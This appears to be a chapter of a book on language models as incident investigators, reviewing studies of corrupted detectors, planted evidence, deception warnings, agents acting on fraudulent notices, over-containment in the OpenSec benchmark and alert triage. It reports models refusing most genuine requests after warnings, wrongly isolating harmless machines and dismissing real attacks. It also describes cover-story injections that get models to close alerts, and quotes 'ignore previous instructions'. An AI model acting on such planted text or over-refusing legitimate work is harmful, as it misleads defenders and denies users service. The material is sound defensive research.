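Suppose three corrupted detectors label a network flow harmless and the one uncorrupted detector labels it a denial-of-service attack. The conflict is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. If the flow is at a distance of 2 from the nearest known attack of that kind and 6 from the nearest harmless flow, the attack label has a trust score of 6/2 = 3 and the harmless label has 2/6 = 0.33. A score above 1 means that the flow most resembles known traffic with that label.

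CAV accepts the majority answer unless the conflict exceeds 0.25 or another family has a higher trust score. In this example, the conflict is below the threshold, but another family has a higher trust score than the majority answer, so CAV escalates the flow. Zhang tried two ways of deciding escalated flows. The first is a fixed rule that chooses whichever of the two leading families has the higher trust score, or abstains if neither score is above 1. The second uses a language model that reads the detectors' answers and the trust scores, with instructions explaining that agreement between tools is not proof.

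The table shows how often each method named the right family, counting abstentions as errors. The ranges cover two conditions, one where the same detectors stayed corrupted and one where the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Qwen, no check | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
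| Llama, no check | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Qwen with the check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Llama with the check | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Check added as a fifth vote | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |

Corrupting one of the four detectors cut the unaided models' accuracy to between 50% and 72%. With three corrupted, no unaided model exceeded 13%, even when Zhang asked it to reason step by step. The models that received the independent check reached 84% to 88%. The fixed rule matched or beat them until three detectors were corrupted, and even then only Qwen clearly beat it, in one of the two conditions.

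The check produced most of this improvement. In an earlier version of the method, Qwen scored 77% with two detectors persistently corrupted. When Zhang removed the trust score and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 42%, so the warning about agreement between tools was a poor substitute for independent evidence.

Comparing each flow with its nearest known neighbour was alone right 100% of the time in every condition, and so beat every method that used the four detectors. Zhang had divided the flows at random, so the known examples came from the same attacks as the test flows, which made the comparison unusually easy. The table therefore shows what models do with a perfect check, which real investigations rarely have.

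### Abstaining when tools disagree

Zhang also varied the confidence that a single corrupted detector reported. Raising it made the models abstain more often but did not make them more likely to adopt the false answer, which they did on at most 9% of flows. Qwen-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the false answer came with 50% confidence and on 13% at 99% confidence. When the false confidence matched the detector's usual level, abstentions reached 25% to 34%. The larger Qwen-14B abstained more often than Qwen-7B at every level.

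An intruder who controls one detector could exploit this without persuading the model of anything. If the model sends a third of the traffic to human analysts, they may have no time for the flows that matter.

Disagreement among uncorrupted detectors had a similar effect. It occurred on 0.67% of all flows, and Zhang selected 300 of these for testing. Llama abstained on 63% of them, although a vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time, so most of the abstentions were unnecessary.

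The unaided models cited conflict between the tools in 94% of their explanations for abstaining on corrupted evidence. In 95% of their explanations for adopting a false answer, they cited the number of tools that agreed. But an intruder who can corrupt several detectors also controls how many of them agree. The explanations may not reveal how a model really decided, but they fit its behaviour.

Models sometimes misread the independent evidence too. With the final version of the check, they adopted the false answer on 100 escalated flows, 94 of them Llama's, even though the trust score favoured the right family every time and 91% of the explanations cited the check. Zhang rewrote the result to state plainly which family it supported and had the model repeat that family before answering. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. Zhang made this change after seeing the test failures and treats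 the gain as a hypothesis to test again.

A summary of suspect evidence can be mistaken for an independent check. In a trial run, Zhang showed the model a single probability calculated from all the detectors' answers. With three detectors corrupted, the model followed the false majority on nearly every flow. Estimating each detector's reliability from how often it agreed with the others also backfired, because two detectors that gave the same false answer appeared highly reliable.

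### When the check makes mistakes

To test an imperfect check, Zhang mislabeled the family of 5% to 30% of the known flows. The check's accuracy fell to 90% with 5% mislabeled and to 59% with 30% mislabeled. With at most one of the four detectors corrupted, CAV was only about as accurate as the faulty check, because the check overruled the detectors even when all four were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead kept accuracy at 98% or higher.

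With two or three corrupted detectors, CAV did better than the extra vote at every error rate. With three corrupted, the scores of models using CAV fell from 81% to 52% as the error rate rose, while the scores of those using the extra vote fell from 27% to 7%.

The better method therefore depends on how likely it is that most of the sources are corrupt. At the lowest error rate, CAV loses about 8 percentage points if no more than one detector is corrupt (90% against 98%) and gains 54 if three are (81% against 27%). Leaving out the case of two corrupt detectors, CAV is worthwhile only if the probability that three are corrupt is above about 13%. At the highest error rate, that threshold rises to about 46%. Few security teams would expect to lose three detectors out of four that often. But if one stolen administrator account can change the output of three detectors, the chance of losing all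 three is roughly the chance of losing that account. The map of write access should show whether any account has that much access.

Zhang's results come from one laboratory dataset and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may weigh conflicting tool outputs better. The simulated adversary also did not adapt to the check. A real intruder shapes the traffic, and altered traffic could mislead both the check and the detectors because they read the same measurements. To catch that, the investigator would need evidence that doesn't depend on the traffic, such as records from the attacked computer.

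### Losing the word "unverified"

An investigator may correctly mark a record as unchecked, but the mark may disappear before anybody acts on the record. Many systems pass findings between language models in summaries and stored notes. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when a note keeps a claim but loses the warning that nobody has verified it. The claims were about permission, not forensic evidence, so the results apply to incident reports only by analogy.

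Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with proper permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Models acting as safety monitors read each request with a note that either warned that the permission was an unverified assertion by another program or stated that the action was authorised. Removing the warning raised Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Some models rarely refused even with the warning, and Mistral-7B approved every request in both versions.

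Ordinary processing sometimes removed the warning, even with no attacker. Models that shortened notes for storage lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, while models that wrote summaries lost it in 10% to 13%. In a full chain with a summariser, a memory and a monitor, approval of the risky requests rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the permission as a fact and moved the warning to a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

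The monitors also rejected many harmless requests when the warning was present, from 47% up to 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The warning mostly made them more likely to refuse any request. Preserving it would therefore stop later models from treating a suspect record as settled, but somebody would still have to check the record.

Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field that later programs read directly, but did not build or test a complete system. In the engineer's case, the field for the claim "the engineer's account opened the files" would list the file server's log as the only source, the intruder as someone who could have written that log, and the laptop backup as a record nobody has checked yet.

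## What happens when a language model is told to consider deception

In Hu's experiment, warning safety monitors that nobody had verified a permission made them approve fewer risky requests, but they also rejected many harmless ones. An instruction to consider deception could likewise make a language-model investigator suspect everything. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, provides two statistics, d′ and c, that can show whether this happens, as long as the investigator judges both genuine and planted evidence.

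### Discrimination and suspicion

Suppose that every record arouses some degree of suspicion, and the investigator calls a record planted when the suspicion passes a threshold. Planted records arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If each group follows a bell curve of the same width, discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of planted evidence that the investigator flags, and F the share of genuine evidence that it flags:

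d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the centre of the genuine group at 0, the centre of the planted group at d′ and the threshold at t, so that z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The negative of their average is t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two centres.

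An investigator with a d′ of 0 flags planted and genuine evidence equally often. The conference teams that examined forged computer records had a d′ of about 2.3 for connections added to a memory image and 0.7 for visits removed from a disk. An investigator with a high c is reluctant to call evidence planted, and one with a low or negative c does so readily.

In this invented example, a warning changes an investigator's behaviour a great deal without improving its discrimination.

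| | Planted evidence flagged (H) | Genuine evidence flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| After the warning | 70% | 19% | 1.40 | 0.18 |

The investigator now catches almost twice as much planted evidence, but it would have done the same if somebody had simply lowered its threshold.

*"He's Guilty!"* (2002), by the psychologists Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin, provides a human precedent. It used signal detection theory to compare police investigators and people trained in lie detection with untrained people. Training and experience made people more likely to judge a statement deceptive, but no better at telling lies from truths.

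Language models can show truth bias, a tendency to believe statements, or lie bias, a tendency to disbelieve them. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) found that models called most statements lies in interrogation settings but leaned towards belief when people talked about their friends.

A few words in the prompt can also shift a model's credibility ratings, though not always because of what they mean. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of genuine information from public agencies and passages generated by other models. General advice to be sceptical moved GPT-OSS-20B towards disbelief by 1.36 on the scale of c, but hardly moved Llama-3.1-8B. A warning about misinformation moved GPT-OSS by 0.35, and a message on an unrelated subject moved it by 0.37. Without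 the unrelated message for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the whole 0.35 shift to the warning's content.

The warning did seem to help two of the models tell genuine passages from generated ones. Gemma-2-27B's chance of rating a genuine passage above a generated one rose from 76% to 82%, and Llama's from 67% to 71%. But an audit of 150 generated passages found that most were true and none was verifiably false. The models were therefore separating generated text from official information rather than falsehood from truth.

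### Experiments with and without true information

A warning can look very effective in an experiment that contains only false claims. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, ranging from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 then invented evidence for each claim and, over several rounds, criticised the authenticity of the evidence and rewrote it in response. After three rounds, one casual remark that an eclipse might affect phones had become a report of interviews with astronomers on Chilean national television.

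Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.8 without evidence to 3.4 with the refined evidence, and Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93%. The first drafts of the evidence had much less effect and sometimes lowered GPT-5's scores. The models could reject crude fabrications but often accepted ones that looked like journalism.

To protect the models, the researchers had an analyst model explain how each piece of evidence might change people's beliefs, and put this warning before the evidence. The warnings reduced average belief by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-4.1 was the best analyst, perhaps because it had invented the evidence itself. Its warnings lowered GPT-5's belief in the subtlest claims from 3.91 to 2.81, which was still above the 1.94 measured without any evidence.

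Wan and colleagues describe the method as recognising deceptive intent. To check whether models can do this, they had GPT-5 sort the evidence by whether it supported the claim directly, indirectly or not at all, and it found support in about 99% of cases. But genuine evidence for a true claim also supports it, so this is a weak test of whether models can recognise deceptive intent. The analyst's instructions have the same weakness, because they require a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true. If the claim were that an outsider had copied the engineer's design files, the analyst would have to warn against the genuine gateway record.

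Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test the warnings on true claims with genuine evidence, so F is unknown and d′ can't be calculated. On the subtlest claims, GPT-4.1's warnings raised the share of false claims that GPT-5 rejected from 26% to 64%. If they also raised the share of true claims it rejected from, for example, 5% to 27%, its discrimination would be unchanged. A larger increase from 5% would mean its discrimination had become worse.

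The analyst may still have done more than spread doubt, because it could draw on its own knowledge. When invented X-ray findings suggested that Bonnie Prince Charlie was a woman, the analyst pointed out that no historical scholarship supported the claim.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scepticism towards both true and false information. Three copies of a model debated a question about common sense, facts or morals, then voted on the answer. Before the debate, one or all of them read a passage that supported either a wrong answer or the right one. In some debates, the researchers added a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable.

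When all three copies had read a false passage, the sentence raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points. When the passage was true or absent, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and chance could explain all of them. These results are better evidence than a fall in belief alone, because a model that merely became less likely to accept any passage should have lost accuracy on the true ones.

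This result doesn't prove that scepticism is harmless when the passages are true, though. The tests on true passages used only 98 to 148 questions per task, so they could have missed a real loss of several points. Becker and colleagues also limit their claim of no significant loss to debates that ended in a vote. The sentence recovered more under false information, up to 28 points, when the last speaker's answer decided the debate, but they don't make the same claim for those debates.

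The researchers also tried adding a verifier, another copy of the model that listed unsupported claims after the other copies had stated their solutions and just before the vote. It never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the three models. An investigator should probably consider deception before settling on an explanation, although the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of using a list of objections instead of a general caution.

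### From doubting a notice to acting on it

A model investigating an incident may lock an account or isolate a server, so its actions matter as well as its judgments. Kanaan and colleagues measured both in another part of their study. They used language models to write 196 false notices from invented organisations, such as a bank asking for an account number and a one-time code, and paired each with a harmless notice from the same organisation. A model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments, messaging people and adding calendar events.

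The models often acted on notices they had just called untrustworthy. The five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. A model investigator that reports a log as suspicious may therefore still rely on the account in it.

Before some trials, the researchers gave the models a 44-word warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification and fees are commonly used for fraud. The warning also advised the models to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. All five models' ratings better distinguished false notices from genuine ones when they were given the warning.

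Their actions did not improve in the same way. In the table below, a refusal to act counts as a verdict that the notice is false, and d′ and c are calculated from the published rates. Each cell gives the figure without the warning, then with it.

| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted on genuine notices | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29%, 7% | 89%, 48% | 1.8, 1.4 | 0.3, −0.8 |
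| Llama-3.1-8B | 75%, 53% | 96%, 78% | 1.1, 0.7 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72%, 52% | 99%, 92% | 1.7, 1.4 | 1.5, 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83%, 79% | 99%, 97% | 1.4, 1.1 | 1.6, 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, 97% | 100%, 100% | too close to the limit | too close to the limit |

With the warning, Gemini acted on far fewer false notices, but it also refused more than half of the genuine requests, and its d′ fell. d′ didn't rise in any of the four models for which these rates allow a reasonable estimate. Chance could produce a fall of this size in any one of them, so we can't conclude that the warning damaged discrimination. But it seems to have made the models more reluctant to act without making them more selective.

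The effect came from the content of the warning. A longer message on an unrelated subject changed the rate of harmful actions by at most 4 percentage points.

Part of the reluctance probably comes from the advice to verify. The models had no tool for contacting an official channel, so a model that followed the advice had to refuse, whether the notice was false or genuine. An investigator that can request an untouched log or a backup can check the evidence instead of refusing.

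The user's request also strongly influenced what the model did. In another test, the user passed on the message and the relevant details and left the decision to the model. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. In an incident investigation, the same kind of influence would come from a manager who has already decided that the engineer is guilty and asks the model to lock his account.

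Even asking for a credibility rating made the models less likely to act harmfully. When Kanaan and colleagues left the question out, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A test that first asks a model whether the evidence looks planted may therefore make the model seem safer than it will be in use.

The researchers tested two longer warnings that included examples of misleading messages, and neither beat the short warning in any model. An earlier trial with 20 notices gave mixed results. A warning with one worked example cut Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for the short warning, but Llama's rate was 32% with the worked example and 20% with the short warning.

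Training had a larger effect than any of these prompts. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse 249 false notices and carry out 249 genuine requests, then tested it on 204 attacks from outside the training set. The trained model acted on 27% of the attacks, compared with 78% for the untrained model, and it still completed 97% of genuine requests. On these figures, d′ doubled from about 1.2 to 2.4. Without the credibility question, the trained model acted on 71% of the attacks, and this result varied a lot between training runs.

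The gain may also depend on how the false and genuine notices differed. In one published training pair, the false notice announces a university closure and demands a financial aid form by five o'clock, while the genuine one invites students to a volunteer fair. A model could learn to separate the two by their urgency, without judging which is true. But a forged login record has no urgent tone, and the account it names may look the same as in a genuine record.

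### An instruction to rely only on what can be checked

A more careful instruction would tell the model when to change its answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on three models, using simulated users who disputed the models' answers to exam questions. The users were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The instruction told the model to treat the user's word as a reason to check the answer again, and to change the answer only for an argument or fact that survived the check. The paper compared this instruction with an ordinary prompt and with a short warning against simply agreeing with the user.

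Standing firm in this experiment corresponds to catching planted evidence when the user is wrong and to a false alarm when the user is right. GPT-6 Luna stood firm more often under every kind of pressure, but its d′ did not improve and fell by 0.37 when users simply disagreed. Ministral 3B gave way about as often as before.

Only Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling the two kinds of user apart, and the improvement is hard to interpret. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced the share of correct answers Llama abandoned from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced the share of valid corrections Llama accepted from 99% to 38%. Llama's original d′ is very uncertain because it had been agreeing with nearly every user. Its most convincing gain came when users cited a textbook, where d′ was 0.93 higher than with the short warning.

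The instruction gave the models little to check. Users insisted, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or named a textbook that the model could not open. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented otherwise. Citing one made five of the seven models tested more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and it made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Planted evidence can have a similar effect if it seems to support a claim and the investigator cannot confirm it.

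Basta and colleagues did provide a check in a second experiment, where the models worked as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change, or claimed to, without that confirmation. They also carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had given up almost every correct answer when users pressed it in the first experiment.

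The task was much easier in this apparently excellent case of discrimination, because the policy named the one message that mattered and that message was always correct. The researchers did not test their instruction here, so we don't know whether it would have added anything to a clear policy and a reliable check.

### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree in large part because the models had different information to use once they doubted the evidence. In the debates, a model that distrusted a passage could answer from its own knowledge. On the commonsense questions, debates among five copies that had read no false passage reached 75% to 87% accuracy. A sceptical model would therefore lose little accuracy by ignoring a true passage, which may explain why one sentence of scepticism seemed to do so little harm.

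The false notices came from invented organisations, so the models had no relevant knowledge and could not make enquiries. A model that doubted a notice could only refuse. The disputed exam questions fall in between, because a model could work through a question again, but it had already got half of the questions wrong several times.

A language model investigating an incident from a single log is in a similar position to the models with the notices. It may know from training how Windows records a login, but not who opened the design files at two in the morning. If it has only records that the intruder could have written, an instruction to consider deception will probably make it suspect genuine and planted records alike. The instruction might prompt a useful check if the model can request a record the intruder couldn't reach. These predictions are inferences from experiments on tasks that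 differ considerably from incident work.

| Experiment | Nearest equivalent in an incident | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, warnings about intent | Several planted records support a false account of a break-in | There were no true claims, and models could reject some falsehoods from general knowledge |
| Becker and colleagues, one sentence of scepticism | Several copies of a model discuss a case after reading the same forged report | Models could often answer correctly without the passage |
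| Kanaan and colleagues, warnings before action | An employee forwards a false security notice and asks the model to act on it | The notices asked the reader to do something, as planted evidence does not |
| Basta and colleagues, revising only on checkable grounds | Someone disputes the investigator's finding and cites a document it can't open | The pressure came from a person in conversation, while a forged log sits silently among genuine ones |

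Results varied as much between models as between tasks. Qwen3-14B acted on almost every notice with or without a warning, while the warning made Gemini-3.6-Flash refuse most genuine requests. A prompt that works with one model may be useless or harmful with another, and companies replace their models often. A security team therefore has to test the investigator it uses, and repeat the test when the model changes.

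### A test for one's own investigator

The team builds each test case in two versions. In the planted version of the engineer's case, an outsider copies the design files and arranges records to incriminate the engineer. In the genuine version, the engineer copies the files himself. Staging both on test machines is best, because a tester who edits logs by hand may leave mistakes that a real intruder would not.

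The planted and genuine versions of a case need to match in everything except the planted evidence and any traces that planting it would leave. Both should contain similar amounts of material and the same innocent oddities, such as a slow clock or a gap in a log. If every planted case contains a foreign address and no genuine case does, the model can get a perfect score by looking for foreign addresses. Before running the test, the team can try to tell the planted cases from the genuine ones using simple features such as the number of log lines, and if it succeeds, it needs to rebuild them.

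In each case, the model should be able to request at least one record that the intruder could not have altered. The team then repeats the cases without that record. If naming deception improves d′ only when the record is available, the improvement depends on being able to check the record, and the team shouldn't expect it in incidents where no such record survives.

The model investigates every case under three prompts:

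- the ordinary prompt
- the ordinary prompt plus a deception hypothesis as specific as the one about planted traces in the engineer's case
- the ordinary prompt plus a control text of equal length, which describes another possibility in the same detail, for example that faulty equipment distorted some of the records

The hypothesis must have the same wording in the planted and genuine versions of a case, or it will reveal the answer. The control shows whether an improvement comes from considering deception or merely from considering one more explanation. It also detects shifts like the one an unrelated message produced in GPT-OSS.

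Asking a model whether evidence is credible can change what it does, so the team should run each case twice. One copy of the model investigates and acts without being asked whether the evidence is planted. A fresh copy investigates the same case and then answers that question, and its answers supply H and F.

The team scores actions separately, against a list of correct actions written before the test. Locking the engineer's account and closing the case is a mistake in the planted version, while leaving a thief's account open because the log might be forged is a mistake in the genuine one. Requesting the backup before acting may be right in both, and the team should count it separately so that a model that checks carefully doesn't look the same as one that does nothing. How much each mistake matters depends on the harm the action causes, such as cutting off an innocent employee.

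The results for 100 planted and 100 genuine cases might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | Planted cases flagged | Genuine cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Control, faulty equipment | 50% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Deception hypothesis | 75% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The control text made the model slightly more likely to judge a case deceptive, but did not improve its ability to tell deceptive cases from the others (measured by d′). The deception hypothesis made that judgment more likely still, but also raised d′ by about 0.55 compared with the control. A gain of that size would be useful, but with only 100 cases of each kind, its margin of error is about ±0.6, so it could be due to chance. With 400 of each, the margin would be about ±0.3. Running the same cases four times would not reduce it that much, because the results would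 still depend on the peculiarities of those cases.

If the model flags none or all of the cases in a group, z becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number flagged and one to the total, so that 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101. The team should also revise its prompts on one set of cases and test them on another, since a prompt can fit peculiarities of the cases used to revise it.

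With a higher d′, the team can catch more planted cases without getting more false alarms than the ordinary prompt produced. It can have the model report a probability that the evidence is planted, then raise the threshold for flagging a case until only 5% of genuine cases exceed it. At a d′ of 2.0, the investigator would then catch about 62% of planted cases, compared with 40% under the ordinary prompt. In the example at the start of this section, where the warning left d′ at 1.4, the same adjustment would bring the share caught back to 40%.

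## Deciding how much suspicion justifies which action

A test with equal numbers of planted and genuine cases measures how well an investigator tells them apart, but in real work most cases are genuine. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 incidents contain planted evidence, and that a detection method catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The method raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are true.

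| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes an alarm much stronger evidence of deception than raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% does. An alarm's likelihood ratio is the share of planted cases flagged divided by the share of genuine cases flagged, so cutting false alarms multiplies the ratio by ten, while catching every planted case multiplies it by only 1.25.

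The result also depends on the prior, the share of incidents that contain planted evidence, which nobody has reliably counted. With the original method, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true if that share were one in 1,000, and 47% would be true if it were one in ten.

### A threshold for each action

An alarm with a 7% chance of being true is a poor reason to accuse anybody, but it may be a good reason to request a backup. To compare the two, let p be the probability that the evidence is planted. If an action gains G when the evidence is planted and loses L when it is genuine, its average result is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

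p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a reliable check takes two hours of work. If the evidence is planted, the check prevents a false accusation that would harm the company as much as losing 200 hours of work, for a net gain of 198 hours. If the evidence is genuine, the company loses the two hours. The check is therefore worth doing if the probability that the evidence is planted is above 2 / (2 + 198), or 1%.

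The table applies the same formula to other actions in the case of the engineer who resigned. All the losses are invented and measured in hours of work.

| Action | Gain if the evidence is planted | Loss if it is genuine | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the evening backup of the engineer's laptop | 198, a false accusation avoided, less two hours' work | 2, the work | 1% |
| Discard the laptop files and the file server's log | 100, a false trail avoided | 300, rebuilding the case from weaker evidence | 75% |
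| Wait a day before locking the engineer's account | 40, disruption to innocent people avoided | 160, damage a thief does in that day | 80% |
| Name a particular outsider as the culprit | 50, a faster recovery | 950, a false public accusation | 95% |

The thresholds are far enough apart that rough estimates will do. Even if the false accusation wasted only 50 hours, the check would be worthwhile when the probability of deception is above 4%.

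For the last action, p has to be the probability that the named outsider planted the evidence. If an investigator is 98% sure that the evidence was planted, but only 60% sure that the outsider did it if someone did, p is about 59%. More proof that the evidence was planted can't raise p above 60%.

Across 1,000 incidents, checking every case would take 2,000 hours and save 2,000. Checking only the original method's 107 alarms would take 214 hours and save 1,600, so even a method whose alarms are mostly false is useful for deciding where to check. Checking the better method's alarms, about 18 in total, would save the same amount and take 36 hours. But if the team discarded evidence at every alarm, it would lose about 28,900 hours overall with the original method and about 2,200 with the better one.

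A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the team does. In the engineer's case, the probability that the traces were planted is 17%, and neither possible result from checking his browser history would move it across a threshold for action. If the evening backup lacked the list of copied files, the probability would rise to 77%. Under these thresholds, that would be just enough to justify discarding the laptop files and the server log, but not enough to justify naming a culprit.

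Waiting to lock the account requires strong justification, partly because locking it helps under either explanation. It stops the engineer if he is the thief and obstructs an intruder who is using his password. If a containment measure makes sense under every serious hypothesis, a team can take it before determining who is guilty.

### Models that contain too much

Hasty containment can also do harm, and an intruder may want it. An intruder who persuades an automated investigator to isolate the wrong server causes an outage without attacking that server.

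OpenSec (2026) is a benchmark that tests how a language model responds to a simulated break-in. A second model plays the intruder, who sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another computer, reaches the data and tries to copy it out. The defending model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. It is scored on the actions it takes, so it gets no credit for only recommending in its report that a computer be isolated.

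In the January 2026 version, four models each handled 40 incidents. They ordered containment in 62.5% to 100% of incidents and made at least one wrong containment in 45% to 82.5%. By late February, the results covered eight models. The third column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of contained incidents with a wrong one | Evidence-gated action rate |
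|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but usually contained something harmless as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most careful in the second column, mainly because they acted less often. When they did act, they also made a wrong containment in most incidents. Inaction had a downside too, because in all 15 incidents where Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing, the intruder got as far as trying to copy out the data.

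The evidence-gated action rate is the share of a model's containment actions that it took after reading trusted evidence about the target. Isolating a computer without first finding a log that mentions it lowers the rate, even if the computer was compromised. This penalizes lucky guesses, but the two models with the highest rates also made wrong containments in the most incidents. A log can mention a computer without incriminating it, so reading about the target is only a minimum requirement.

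OpenSec gives one point for a correct containment and takes away half a point for a wrong one, up to a limit. By the formula above, containing a computer raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is compromised exceeds one in three. A hospital that would lose more from an outage than from a slow response would want a higher threshold.

The benchmark tests restraint when some of the evidence is hostile. It doesn't test the effect of a deception hypothesis, because no model investigated the same incidents with and without one. Every incident includes instructions planted for the model to read, so the benchmark is partly a test of prompt injection. But these instructions probably don't explain most of the errors, because GPT-5.2 acted on the most effective kind in 25% of cases, far below its 82.5% rate of wrong containment. With 40 incidents per model, each percentage could be off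 by up to 15 points. Newer models have replaced all eight models tested.

### Models that dismiss real attacks

A more recent experiment found the opposite error when a model's job was to close alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's network with 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them. An automatic detector raised alerts, and a language model closed the ones it considered harmless. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks the detector had caught, so no analyst would have seen them.

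An intruder could make this worse by planting evidence. Canale had another model write text for fields that an intruder controls, such as the command that starts a program. After each attempt, the attacking model learned only whether the alert had been closed, and could then try again. Fixed instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Cover stories, such as a claim that a debugging tool had approval for an urgent repair, worked better. They count as planted evidence because they contain no instructions. Among attacks that Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had not already dismissed, cover stories led it to dismiss 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

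Training can also give a model a threshold that nobody deliberately chose. Canale trained a small model with the rewards below.

| Decision | If the alert is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to a person | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns an average reward of 1 − 2p and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 40%, which is a reckless threshold for a security team. Before this training, the model closed 36% of real alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale considers the rewards a plausible cause but could not test this directly, partly because the trained models output 90% confidence with every answer.

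The model did less harm when a fixed policy limited its authority. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, the policy sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to an analyst regardless of the model's assessment, and Gemini 4 removed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it removed four. Much of the improvement came from a better detector.

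### Attackers who expected decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) examined how a warning about deception affects skilled people. The researchers recruited 132 red teamers, professionals who attack networks to find their weaknesses. Each worked alone for a day on a simulated company network with 50 real computers. Some networks also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost like real computers but were impossible to break into. The researchers warned some participants in both groups, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network. They changed the conditions on a second day.

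Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the first day's attacks by 123 participants.

| Group | People | Average number of successful attacks they reported | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
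| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

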